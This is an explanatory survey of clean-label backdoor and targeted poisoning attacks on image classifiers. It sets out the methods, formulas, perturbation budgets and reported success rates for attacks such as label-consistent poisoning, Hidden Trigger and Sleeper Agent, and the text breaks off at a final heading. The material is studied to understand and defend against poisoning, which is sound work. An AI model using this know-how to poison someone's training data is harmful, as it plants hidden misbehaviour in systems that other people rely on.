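# Clean-label backdoor attacks on image classifiers: adversarial, transferred and natural triggers

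## What a clean-label backdoor is and why the simple version fails

A clean-label backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier's training images. The attacker alters some images of one class, say birds, and leaves their "bird" labels unchanged. A classifier trained on this data works normally, except that it outputs "bird" for any image containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, whatever else the image shows. Earlier backdoor attacks relied on wrong labels, which a person inspecting the data could spot. A clean-label attack avoids this because the altered images still look like birds and are labelled as birds.

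### Classifiers, training and poisoned data

An image classifier takes an image and returns one of a fixed list of classes. The image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (for red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic steps using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The last step produces a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

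Training is the search for good parameters. It requires n images xᵢ with known labels yᵢ, and a loss function L, which is large when the network gives the recorded label a low probability and small when it gives that label a high one. The aim is to find the parameters θ with the lowest average loss:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of images, calculates how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Images that are hard for the model to classify have the largest influence on what it learns. The most common loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. An image with p = 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05, while an image with p = 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Each image pushes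 up the network's score for its label with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so the second image's push is about twenty times stronger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) build their whole approach in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* on the greater influence of hard images.

Neural networks need large labelled datasets, and the people who train them often gather images from sources they cannot verify. This lets an attacker poison the training set by adding crafted examples. Poisoning that merely ruins the model's accuracy is easy to catch, because the owner will normally test the model on held-out images and discard it if it does badly. A backdoored model passes this test because it behaves normally on images without the trigger, and the held-out images do not contain it.

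Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the backdoor attack in *BadNets*, in the form now called dirty-label. They copied some training images, stamped a small pattern on the copies, changed the labels to the class they wanted, and trained a network on the mixture. For handwritten digits, the pattern could be as small as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the network gave the false digit on at least 99.91% of marked images, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A network trained on US traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.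 They found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present.

### The attacker, and how to measure success

The attacker in *BadNets* is a company to which the user has outsourced the training, and it can change the data, the learning settings and even the finished weights. Clean-label research generally assumes a much weaker attacker. In the usual setup, which *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the attacker can manipulate a limited share of the training images but has no control over the training procedure, the network's architecture or the optimisation. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a realistic case, in which a face-recognition dataset is assembled from the photographs of many users, each of whom controls only their own. The attacker must also be able to put the trigger on an image once the model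 is in use.

Attacks differ a good deal in what they assume the attacker knows, which affects how seriously to take their results. Turner and colleagues mostly assume the attacker fully knows the architecture and training method and has access to data like the victim's. Zeng and colleagues assume the attacker has some images of the target class (the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images) and public images from the same general kind of task, but no data from the victim's other classes.

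The main measure is the attack success rate. Write f for the trained classifier, T for the operation of adding the trigger, t for the target class and y for the true label of a test image x. Then

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Images from the target class are excluded because that label is correct for them. Most attacks are all-to-one, meaning that the trigger should redirect images of every other class to the target. A source-specific attack redirects only one chosen class, and researchers compute its rate over that class alone, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The rate can also be above zero without any poisoning. Yang and colleagues measured 5.20% when they applied their trigger to images for an unpoisoned model, presumably because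 the pattern causes some errors and a few of them land in the target class.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Target-class accuracy is the same share for the target class alone. Zeng and colleagues argue that clean-label work should report it separately, because all the altered images are in that class and the loss of accuracy is concentrated there. With ten classes of equal size, a ten-point drop in target-class accuracy lowers clean accuracy by only one point, which is easy to overlook.

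The perturbation budget limits how far the attacker may change a training image, to help the image get past a human inspector. Researchers usually state it per pixel value. A budget of 16/255 means that no value changes by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. At test time there may be no inspector, or no time for inspection, so many attackers use test-time amplification, adding a stronger copy of the trigger than the one in the training data. Zeng and colleagues triple their trigger from 16/255 to 48/255. In Turner and colleagues' attack, switching from a faint corner pattern to a fully visible one at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint pattern's rate was already above 20%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the trigger was at test time.

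Poisoning rates need similar care, because researchers quote them as a share of either the target class or the whole training set. CIFAR-10, the small dataset used in most of this work, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. If an attacker targeting the bird class alters 75 of its images, the rate is 75/5,000 = 1.5% of the target class, or 75/50,000 = 0.15% of the training set. The gap widens with more classes. Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 images in a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, or 40% of the target class and 0.4% of the training set.

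### How wrong labels give an attack away

Dirty-label poisoning works even for a much weaker attacker than the one in *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues, who set no limit on how many images their attacker could poison, reported success with poisoned images making up 10% of the digit training set. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 relabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough. An attacker who cared only about effectiveness would have little reason to look for another method.

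A frog labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who inspects it, which is a problem for the attacker. Nobody checks 50,000 images by hand, but a simple filter can pick out some of the poisoned ones for inspection. Turner and colleagues tested a deliberately crude filter. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, few enough to inspect by hand or obtain from a trusted source. They then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them dirty-label poisons, by loss. A mislabelled image should have a high loss, since even a mediocre classifier gives the label "bird" a low probability when the image shows a frog. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

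That inspection is enough to expose the attack, even though it missed around 80 poisons and most of the 300 suspect images were not poisoned. The owner would see twenty wrongly labelled images with the same black-and-white square in the corner, and could then search the rest of the data for the square.

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier draft of the same work, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry accepted that some filter would probably flag their images as outliers, and did not try to evade it. They required only that the images look plausible to the person who then examines them. Ordinary datasets contain many poor photographs, so an odd-looking picture of a bird labeled "bird" is unlikely to cause alarm.

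### Why correct labels defeat the plain trigger

The simplest clean-label attack keeps the stamp and drops the relabelling. The attacker puts the corner pattern on images that really are birds, leaves their labels alone, and hopes the network learns to associate the pattern with the class. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with each of the ten classes as the target in turn. The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 altered images. With 1,250 altered images, or 25% of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. That is more than sixteen times as many images as the dirty-label attack needed for a much better result.

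Zeng and colleagues tested both versions. With the *BadNets* patch on 25 CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 88.12% when they changed the labels and 2.60% when they did not. With a different trigger, blended into the image, the rates were 77.99% and 1.40%. Their other two datasets are less informative about the effect of labels because the patch had almost no success under either labelling, with 3 poisoned images in a collection of celebrity faces and 50 in a 200-class set of small photographs.

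The simple clean-label attack fails because the network can reduce its loss without using the patch. In a dirty-label attack, the network trains on a frog, a ship and a dog, all with the patch and all labelled "bird". Nothing in the content of these images supports the label, so the loss is high and each one causes large weight updates. The patch is the one feature they share, so learning to respond to it is the easiest way to reduce the loss. In the clean-label version, the patched images are birds labelled "bird". Their wings and beaks are enough to predict the label, so the loss soon drops close to zero, leaving little gradient for learning the patch. The unaltered birds in the class make the attack harder still, because the network has to learn what birds look like to classify them.

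Learning the patch would not be enough. At test time the trigger appears on a ship, and the network has to classify the image as "bird" despite the ship's features. Clean-label training, unlike dirty-label training, contains no examples of this conflict, so the network may associate the patch only weakly with the class and still classify the image as a ship. In Turner and colleagues' strong version of the requirement, reliance on the pattern has to overpower the whole signal from the image's natural features.

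The simple attack does work if the attacker stamps enough images. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, stamping about 70% of the target class raised the success rate above 90%. But accuracy on the target class fell from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, and an owner who checked accuracy class by class would notice. Turner and colleagues stamped all 5,000 images of a class. Because the pattern then appeared on every training image of the target class and on no others, it predicted the class perfectly, and the network relied on it so completely that it misclassified the entire target class whenever the pattern was missing.

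### Targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger

The term "clean-label" comes from a neighbouring kind of attack, and the two are easy to confuse. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out to change the prediction for one test image, chosen in advance, which the attacker never modifies. There is no trigger. The poison is a correctly labelled image b of some other class, altered very slightly so that the network's internal description of it resembles that of the chosen image s. If φ(x) stands for this description (the values in the layer just before the output), then

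poison = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the poison towards the chosen image in the network's feature space, and the second, with weight β, keeps it looking like b to a human. When training moves the class boundary to put the poison on the side of its correct label, the chosen image tends to end up on that side too, because it is close to the poison.

A single poison can be enough when the victim retrains only the last layer of a network. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ready-made network to separate dogs from fish, and their one-poison attack succeeded for all 1,099 test images they tried. They point out that this setup favored the attack, because the layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801) and so could always fit the poison. When they retrained all the layers, a single poison failed, because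 the early layers adjusted and moved the poison's description back among those of its own class. The attack then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the chosen image, and worked roughly 60% of the time when the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) extended the approach to models the attacker does not know, and *MetaPoison* (2020) extended it to networks trained from scratch.

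Targeted poisoning works where the attacker cannot tamper with the input, such as at a staffed security desk, but it affects only images chosen before training. A backdoor can affect images that nobody had in mind during the poisoning, as long as someone can add the trigger to them. The two attacks' success rates also measure different things. The 60% success rate from Shafahi and colleagues is the share of separate attacks that succeeded, each with its own retrained model, whereas a backdoor's success rate is the share of test images on which it succeeds against a single model.

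### Ways round the difficulty

Backdoor attackers who keep the labels correct therefore have to make the network rely less on the image's own features and more on the trigger. Turner and colleagues distort the image slightly so that its natural features are no longer enough to determine the label. Others leave the trigger out of the training data and alter target-class images until they affect training much as images with the trigger would. The remaining approaches look for a trigger that networks learn more easily than a corner patch. Some researchers compute one on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's. Others use a regular geometric pattern, a reflection like those in window glass, or an ordinary object that could naturally appear in the photograph.

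## Making the training images harder to classify: the label-consistent attack

Turner and colleagues kept the corner stamp, but before adding it they altered each chosen image to make it harder for a network to classify while keeping it recognisable to a person. The network would then have to rely on the stamp to predict the label. They called this a label-consistent attack, and developed it in a 2018 draft and a fuller 2019 paper.

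### Adversarial examples

The attack exploits neural networks' known vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Random changes of the same size rarely have this effect, so the attacker uses the network's gradients to find changes that do. Training calculates how the loss depends on each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower it. The attacker instead holds the parameters fixed, calculates how the loss depends on each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. An image has thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes that each raise the loss slightly can together change the prediction.

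Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools others, even those with a different architecture. An attacker can therefore compute them without the victim's model. Attackers normally use them to fool a trained classifier, but Turner and colleagues used them to cause errors during training. They computed the changes once, on a separate network that they had already trained, and the victim's network then learned from the altered images.

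### Two ways to harden an image

One of their methods uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image. Moving gradually from one latent vector to another changes one picture into the other through fairly realistic intermediate images, whereas averaging the pixels of two photographs looks like a double exposure. To harden an image x₁ from the target class, Turner and colleagues picked an image x₂ from another class and searched for the latent vector that best reproduced each one:

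zᵢ = argmin over z of ‖xᵢ − G(z)‖₂

They then generated an image from a point between the two vectors:

x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

Here τ is the fraction of the distance moved towards the wrong class. The formula printed in the paper has the two weights the other way round, but its pictures and results use τ in this sense. The generator reproduces the originals only roughly, so images look noticeably different even at τ = 0. In a test on the deer class, values below 0.2 gave hardly any improvement over the plain stamp. Images usually stayed plausible up to 0.2, so the attack uses that value.

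The other method uses adversarial perturbations. Given a trained network with parameters θ, it looks for the image that has the highest loss while staying within a distance ε of the original:

x_adv = argmax over x′ of L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The label y stays the same. Turner and colleagues solved this optimization problem with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the allowed region, it moves the image back to the nearest point inside. They took 100 steps of length 1.5ε/100 and then added the trigger to the resulting image.

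The subscript p sets how distance is measured. The per-value limits common in this field, such as 16/255, use the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. For their main experiments, Turner and colleagues used the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with a limit of 300 on the 0-to-255 scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a change of norm 300 spread evenly would shift each one by 300/√3,072, or about 5.4 grey levels. Some values can change by more if others change by less. Shifting every value by 8 levels would exceed the limit, with an l2 norm of about 443.

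Larger perturbation limits made the attack stronger but the labels less believable. At a limit of 300, every image that Turner and colleagues inspected still matched its label. At 600, an image occasionally seemed to show another class, and at 1,200 this happened often. Turner and colleagues judged the images themselves, which is weaker evidence than a test with people who did not know about the attack.

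Turner and colleagues computed the perturbations on adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples with correct labels and so become harder to fool. Raising such a network's loss requires changes that are also meaningful to people, and large perturbations make an image start to resemble another class. They expected this to strengthen the attack, and it did so substantially at a perturbation limit of 600. At 300, the limit they adopted, perturbations from an ordinary network worked about as well.

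### Results on CIFAR-10

Turner and colleagues made each of the ten classes the target in turn, and altered 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 of its training images. They attacked a residual network (ResNet), a common type of deep image classifier. The first experiments used the fully visible stamp, a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white square.

With adversarial perturbations limited to a size of 300, altering 75 images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes, whereas the plain stamp was ineffective below 300 images. The dirty-label attack also needed 75 images, but it was more reliable across classes. With larger perturbations and airplane as the target, altering 75 images gave success rates above 70%. GAN interpolation also generally beat the plain stamp, but by a smaller margin.

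Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, at 87%, or 92% with data augmentation (random changes to the training images, described below). The exception was when the attack altered all 5,000 images of the target class. The network then came to rely on the trigger alone, as described earlier, and overall accuracy fell by up to ten percentage points, which is all that one class in ten can contribute.

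They also applied the filter that had exposed the dirty-label attack to data containing 300 poisoned airplane images. With the adversarial version, only one of the 20 most suspicious images was poisoned, and its label looked correct. Among the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss from each method, the GAN images were often badly distorted, but none was clearly mislabelled. The attack is therefore hard to detect by looking for wrong labels, though looking for distorted images might work better, at least against the GAN version.

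### Fainter triggers and data augmentation

A black-and-white square in the corner of a photograph looks suspicious even when the label is right. Turner and colleagues made the square fainter by adding a fixed amount to the image's colour values where the pattern is white and subtracting the same amount where it is black. They tried amounts of 16, 32 and 64 on the dog class. With 75 altered images, none of the faint triggers worked. With 300, all of them did. The success rate rose with each doubling of the amount, and the fully visible square did no better than the faint one at 64.

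Data augmentation caused more trouble for the attack. Most people who train image classifiers randomly flip and crop the training images to add variety. A flip moves the stamp to another corner, and a crop can remove it. With augmentation, the one-corner trigger failed almost completely on nearly all classes.

Turner and colleagues made the trigger withstand flips and crops by putting the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that it looks the same after a flip and at least one copy survives a crop. On the frog class, the four-corner trigger's success rate passed 80% once they had altered 300 or more images. Augmentation raised the success rate. They conjecture that augmentation makes the images harder to classify and so makes the trigger more useful to the network, which fits their general explanation. Without augmentation, the four-corner trigger did little better than the one-corner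 version, so its advantage cannot come mainly from having more stamped pixels.

The final version of the attack combined all of these changes: adversarial perturbations limited to 300, the faintest trigger (16) in all four corners, and augmented training. It needed at least 300 altered images per target class, or 0.6% of the training set. The faint trigger's success varied considerably between classes. The jump to nearly 100% success with a full-strength trigger at test time, mentioned earlier, came from this version. Where it occurred, the network had evidently learned the pattern well, but the faint trigger was too weak to outweigh the rest of the image.

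### Why harder images help

During training, Turner and colleagues tracked the network's loss on 300 poisoned automobile images. With the trigger present, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high throughout. The network classified ordinary cars well but never learned to recognise these cars by their own features, so it must have relied heavily on the trigger. The other nine target classes showed the same pattern.

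*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) gives a short version of this explanation, which is that images that are hard to classify force the network to use the trigger. Another experiment by Turner and colleagues shows that difficulty is only part of the explanation. They replaced the adversarial perturbation with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount, and varied its strength. A little noise made the attack on the dog class more effective, but a lot of noise made it much less effective. If only difficulty mattered, heavy noise should have worked best, because it leaves almost nothing to recognise.

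They argue that a heavily noisy image contains no features that compete with the trigger. Even a weak association between trigger and label is enough to classify it correctly, so training doesn't force the network to learn the strong association that the attacker needs at test time.

This also explains why adversarial perturbation works better than interpolation. Interpolated images tend to be blurry and lack strong features of either class, so a weak association between the stamp and the label is again enough. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, whether or not a person can see them. During training, the network may get a bird with frog-like features, a stamp and the label "bird", and it can classify the image correctly only by giving the stamp more weight than the frog-like features. The same conflict arises when the attacker stamps a real frog at test time. Dirty-label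 poisoning also creates this conflict in training, but it does so by labelling real frogs as birds, which a human inspector can see is wrong. The adversarial version creates a similar conflict with an image that looks to the inspector like a slightly odd bird.

The explanation implies that some images make better poisons than others. Early clean-label attacks still altered a random subset of images. *Wicked Oddities* gives this as one reason they needed many poisoned images or had low success rates.

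### An attacker with less knowledge

Turner and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who does not know the victim's architecture and has only a different dataset. They computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained VGG network, using 50,000 images from CINIC-10. This dataset has the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10 but consists largely of shrunken ImageNet photographs. The victim was still a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They chose VGG to make the test demanding, because adversarial examples transfer less well between VGG networks and ResNets.

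The attack became somewhat weaker but still had a much higher success rate than the plain stamp. An attacker without a generative model can instead blend the pixels of each target-class image with those of a random CINIC-10 image. This was less effective than GAN interpolation but still better than the plain stamp.

Even this weaker attacker had tens of thousands of labelled images covering all of the victim's classes. An attacker with only images of the target class could not train such a surrogate model.

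### Deriving poisons from a generalisation bound

The hard-example explanation came from intuition and experiments. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions under which a clean-label backdoor is mathematically certain to work. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data, given its error on the training data. The usual bounds assume that the training data is a random sample of the data the model will later be used on, and poisoning breaks this assumption. Because a backdoor has two goals, Yu and colleagues proved two bounds. Yang and colleagues later named the resulting attack GenBound.

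One bound concerns accuracy on clean images. Let α be the share of the target class that the attacker alters, N the number of training images, m the number of classes, and W and D the width and depth of the network. Then, with probability close to 1 − δ,

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × training error + O(√(mW²D²/(N(1 − α)²)) + √(ln(2/δ)/(N(1 − α))))

where the training error is the error on the poisoned training set and O hides a constant factor. The proof relies on the images that the attacker left alone, which are still a fair sample of every class. If the network fits the training set and N is large enough, its clean error has to be small. The factor in front of the training error is about 4.2 when α is 10% and 6 when it is 50%, and it grows without limit as α approaches 100%. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' finding that the network lost the target class when they altered all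 of it.

For a real network, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. With ten classes, 50,000 images, a width of 512 and a depth of 18, the first square root is about 130 even without the constant factor, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The result is best read as a description of how the error behaves as the dataset grows.

The other bound concerns the backdoor itself. In this attack the perturbation is also the trigger, and the attacker computes a separate perturbation P(x) for each image x, both in training and at test time. Let F be the backdoored network, G a comparison network trained on clean data, and t the target class. The proof needs three conditions:

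- The trigger is adversarial for the clean network. On triggered images of the target class, G gives the correct class an average probability of at most a small number a.
- Triggers are similar across classes. The chance of any given trigger on an image from another class is at most λ times its chance on a target-class image. If every image gets the same trigger, λ = 1.
- The backdoor responds to the trigger itself. The difference between the scores that F and G give to class t is nearly the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on an image, with an average discrepancy of at most b.

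Under these conditions, with high probability,

backdoor error ≤ λ · O((1/α)(R + C) + √(ln(1/δ)/(Nα)) + a + b + (λ − 1)/λ)

The backdoor error is the share of triggered images that F does not assign to the target class. R is the average loss on the poisoned training set, and C measures the network's flexibility, which normally matters less as the dataset grows.

F has fitted its training data, so it gives triggered target-class images a high target score, while G gives them a low score because the trigger is adversarial. The difference must come from the backdoor, and the last condition means that the trigger alone would produce nearly the same difference. Images from other classes receive similar triggers, so their target scores rise by about as much, and F assigns them to the target class. The adversarial condition formalizes Turner and colleagues' requirement that the poisoned images be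 hard to classify. Under the theory, the trigger should also be easy to learn and similar from image to image.

The last condition is the hardest to guarantee. Yu and colleagues show that it holds if the trigger is a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that a linear classifier can use it to separate poisoned images from clean ones, but their result needs strong assumptions. The trigger must make every clean-trained network under consideration misclassify every image, and it must be almost the same for all images. The difference between the poisoned and clean networks must also respond to simple patterns in a specific way, which Yu and colleagues prove only for linear functions and increasing functions of them. They assume it for deep networks, so the theory guides the design of the attack but doesn't guarantee that it will work on a ResNet.

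Their trigger puts a shortcut pattern in the top left corner and adversarial noise over the rest of the image. They compared this combination with each part alone on CIFAR-10, altering 1% of the training set (10% of the target class) and using the same perturbation budget in training and at test time. They also tried fixed random noise and a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that causes a model to misclassify almost any image.

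| Trigger | Success rate at 16/255 | Success rate at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random noise | 12% | 99% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 51% | 92% |
| Adversarial noise, different for each image | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut pattern | 30% | 93% |
| Combination | 93% | 99% |

At 16/255 the combination clearly beats everything else, as the theory suggests. At 32/255 fixed random noise does equally well, so the combination is only worth using when the attacker has to keep the perturbation small. Adversarial noise alone also reaches 80% at 32/255, even though it varies a lot from image to image. Similarity between triggers helps the proof, but this result shows that it isn't strictly necessary in practice.

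Yu and colleagues also tested separately whether the network learns the trigger and whether the trigger can override an image. With a budget of 8/255, the network assigned only 33% of triggered test images to the target class, but 98% when the same triggers were on a plain grey background. It had learned the trigger almost perfectly, but the features of real photographs usually outweighed it. This matches what Turner and colleagues found when they strengthened their faint trigger at test time.

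The attack works across architectures. Yu and colleagues computed the triggers on small networks unrelated to the victim's, and the success rate at 16/255 was at least 90% on three different victim networks. But the attack depends on the data. They trained the small networks on half of the victim's original training set, and a trigger made for CIFAR-10 does not work on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Triggers made for CIFAR-100 reached a 92% success rate with 0.8% of the training set altered. That is 400 images, or 80% of the target class, because each class has only 500 training images.

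## Imitating a hidden trigger with a surrogate model: Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent

The label-consistent attack stamps its trigger on the training images, where an inspector may notice it. Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent use a small colourful patch as the trigger and show it to the network only at test time. To prepare the training data, the attacker adds faint noise that looks nothing like the patch to some images of the target class. The attacker computes this noise on a surrogate model so that training on the noisy images affects a network much as training on mislabelled images with the patch would.

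Both attacks are source-specific, meaning the patch should make the model classify images from a particular source class as the target class. In the examples below, the source class is frogs and the target class is birds.

### Hidden Trigger: matching features

Saha and colleagues' Hidden Trigger attack adapts the feature collision method from *Poison Frogs*. There, the poisoned image imitates one particular test image in the network's feature space. Here, it imitates a source-class image with the patch on it. Let b be a photograph of a bird, s̃ a photograph of a frog with the patch added, and φ(x) the network's internal description of an image x. Then

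poison = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(s̃)‖², subject to ‖x − b‖∞ ≤ ε

The constraint keeps every pixel within ε of its value in the original bird image and replaces the penalty term that *Poison Frogs* used for the same purpose. The attacker repeats the optimization for many bird images, matching each to a different patched frog.

Suppose the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains the last layer on data that includes the poisons. As in *Poison Frogs*, training moves the class boundary until the poisons are on the bird side, and patched frogs end up there too because their features are nearly the same as the poisons'. Ordinary frogs stay on the frog side because the training data contains many of them with the right label. The poisons imitate many different frogs with the same patch, so the effect extends to patched frogs the attacker never used.

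This works only if the victim's network computes nearly the same features as the surrogate. The attacker tunes the noise to the surrogate, so a different network may represent the poisoned image as just a slightly noisy bird. Because the image is easy to classify and contains no patch, that network would then learn nothing about the trigger from it.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how far the attack depends on its original setting. They first closely reproduced that setting, in which the victim retrains only the last layer of the same network the attacker used. This was a variant of AlexNet, an early design that few people still use. The attacker altered 800 CIFAR-10 images (1.6% of the training set) with a budget of 16/255 and used an 8-by-8-pixel patch. The attack succeeded in 69% of 100 trials, each with one patched test image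 and randomly chosen classes. With a more modern ResNet-18 as the victim, the success rate was as low as 18%. It was also below 20% when the victim's architecture differed from the surrogate's.

They then ran the attack under standard conditions for comparing many attacks, with a budget of 8/255 and a 5-by-5 patch. Hidden Trigger succeeded in 10% of trials when the victim reused the attacker's frozen network, which had learned its features from a different dataset. These conditions differ from the original ones in several ways, so no single change explains the drop from 69%. When the victim trained a network from scratch on data with 500 poisons, the rate was 2.67%. *DFB* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similarly low rate of 5.32% with 50 poisons.

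### From matching features to matching gradients

A network trained from scratch has no fixed features for the attacker to match, but it does learn by gradient descent. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients for targeted poisoning. It alters correctly labelled images until their gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of a chosen test image with the wrong label. Training on the altered images then pushes the network towards misclassifying the test image, for attackers who cannot use the simplest method, which is to add the mislabelled test image to the training set.

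Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with feature collision by changing only the attacker's objective. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. Against a shallow six-layer network, with a looser budget, the rates were 86% and 53%. Feature collision can therefore work against a small network trained from scratch, but it almost always fails against a deeper one.

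Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, turned gradient matching into a backdoor attack by replacing the single test image with a whole class of patched images. (The attack has nothing to do with the later work on language models called "sleeper agents".) They state the attacker's task as a two-level problem. Let F be the network, p the patch, t the target class and δᵢ the change to training image xᵢ. The attacker wants to

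minimise over δ: the average of L(F(x + p; θ(δ)), t) over source-class images x

where θ(δ) = argmin over θ of Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here x + p means the image x with the patch on it. The attacker may alter only M training images and may change each pixel value by at most ε. The first line is the attacker's goal of making the trained network classify patched frogs as birds. The second line describes the victim, who trains normally on the poisoned data.

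Solving this exactly would mean calculating how each pixel change affects every step of a full training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. Souri and colleagues instead compare two gradients on a surrogate with parameters θ:

g_poison = (1/M) Σ ∇L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), over the M poisoned images

g_attack = (1/K) Σ ∇L(F(x + p; θ), t), over K patched source-class images

Both gradients are with respect to θ. The second is the gradient that a dirty-label attack would produce, since it comes from patched frogs with the label "bird". The attacker changes the pixels of the poisoned images to minimise

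A = 1 − (g_poison · g_attack) / (‖g_poison‖ ‖g_attack‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. A is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The attacker takes 250 optimisation steps, starting from random noise.

### A two-dimensional example

A network with only two parameters might have g_attack = (3, 4), and an unaltered bird image might have the gradient (1, −2). Their dot product is 3 − 8 = −5 and their lengths are 5 and √5, so the cosine is about −0.45 and A is about 1.45. If the victim takes a training step of size 0.01 on this image, the parameters change by (−0.01, +0.02). The attacker's loss changes by approximately 3 × (−0.01) + 4 × 0.02 = +0.05, so the network becomes slightly less likely to call a patched frog a bird.

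Now suppose the attacker's noise changes the bird's gradient to (2, 1), which has the same length as before. The dot product is now 10, the cosine is about 0.89 and A is about 0.11. The same training step changes the parameters by (−0.02, −0.01), which lowers the attacker's loss by 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The victim is still training on a correctly labelled picture of a bird, but the step also helps to install the backdoor. With perfect alignment, the attacker's loss would have fallen by about 0.11.

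The example also shows a weakness of the objective, which is that an attacker who matches only the gradient's direction may end up with well-aligned poisons that are too weak to matter. A gradient of (0.02, 0.01) has the same direction and value of A as (2, 1), but it lowers the attacker's loss by only 0.001. Geiping and colleagues ignore length because gradients vary enormously in size during training, which makes an exact match at every stage unrealistic.

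They also proved that if the two gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the attacker's loss. The first condition is hard to meet because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of parameters, while the victim's network starts from random values and passes through many others. Measurements suggest that the alignment carries over to some extent. When Geiping and colleagues followed a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18 through training, both began with positive alignment, but only the poisoned network kept it to the end.

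### Choosing the images and retraining the surrogate

Souri and colleagues added two steps that make the poisons stronger. In one, they calculate the gradient of every target-class image on the clean surrogate and alter only the M images with the largest gradient norms. This partly fixes the weakness in the example, because these images already have the most influence on training. They are also roughly the images that are hardest for the surrogate to classify. Turner and colleagues instead made images hard to classify by adding adversarial perturbations.

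The other step is to retrain the surrogate. Noise computed on a clean network may fit that network too closely, since the victim's network will change as it trains on the poisons. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate every 50 optimisation steps on data that includes the current poisons, then continue with the new parameters. They do this four times.

They measured how much each step contributed on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks. They altered 500 images (1% of the training set and 10% of the target class) with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

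| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom right corner | 19% |
| Patch in a random position | 34% |
| Random position and retraining | 59% |
| Random position and image selection | 63% |
| Random position, retraining and image selection | 85% |

Image selection nearly doubles the success rate. It takes little compute because it needs gradients from only one trained network. Retraining takes much more, since each round requires 40 passes through the dataset. Two rounds gave a 71% success rate and eight gave 86%, so there is little reason to go beyond four. On ImageNet, two rounds doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%.

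The attack also has to work when the victim uses data augmentation. Geiping and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the poisoned images at each optimisation step so that the noise would also work on altered copies. In their targeted attack, this raised the success rate against such a victim from 33% to 91%. Souri and colleagues adopted the same technique.

### Results when the attacker knows the architecture

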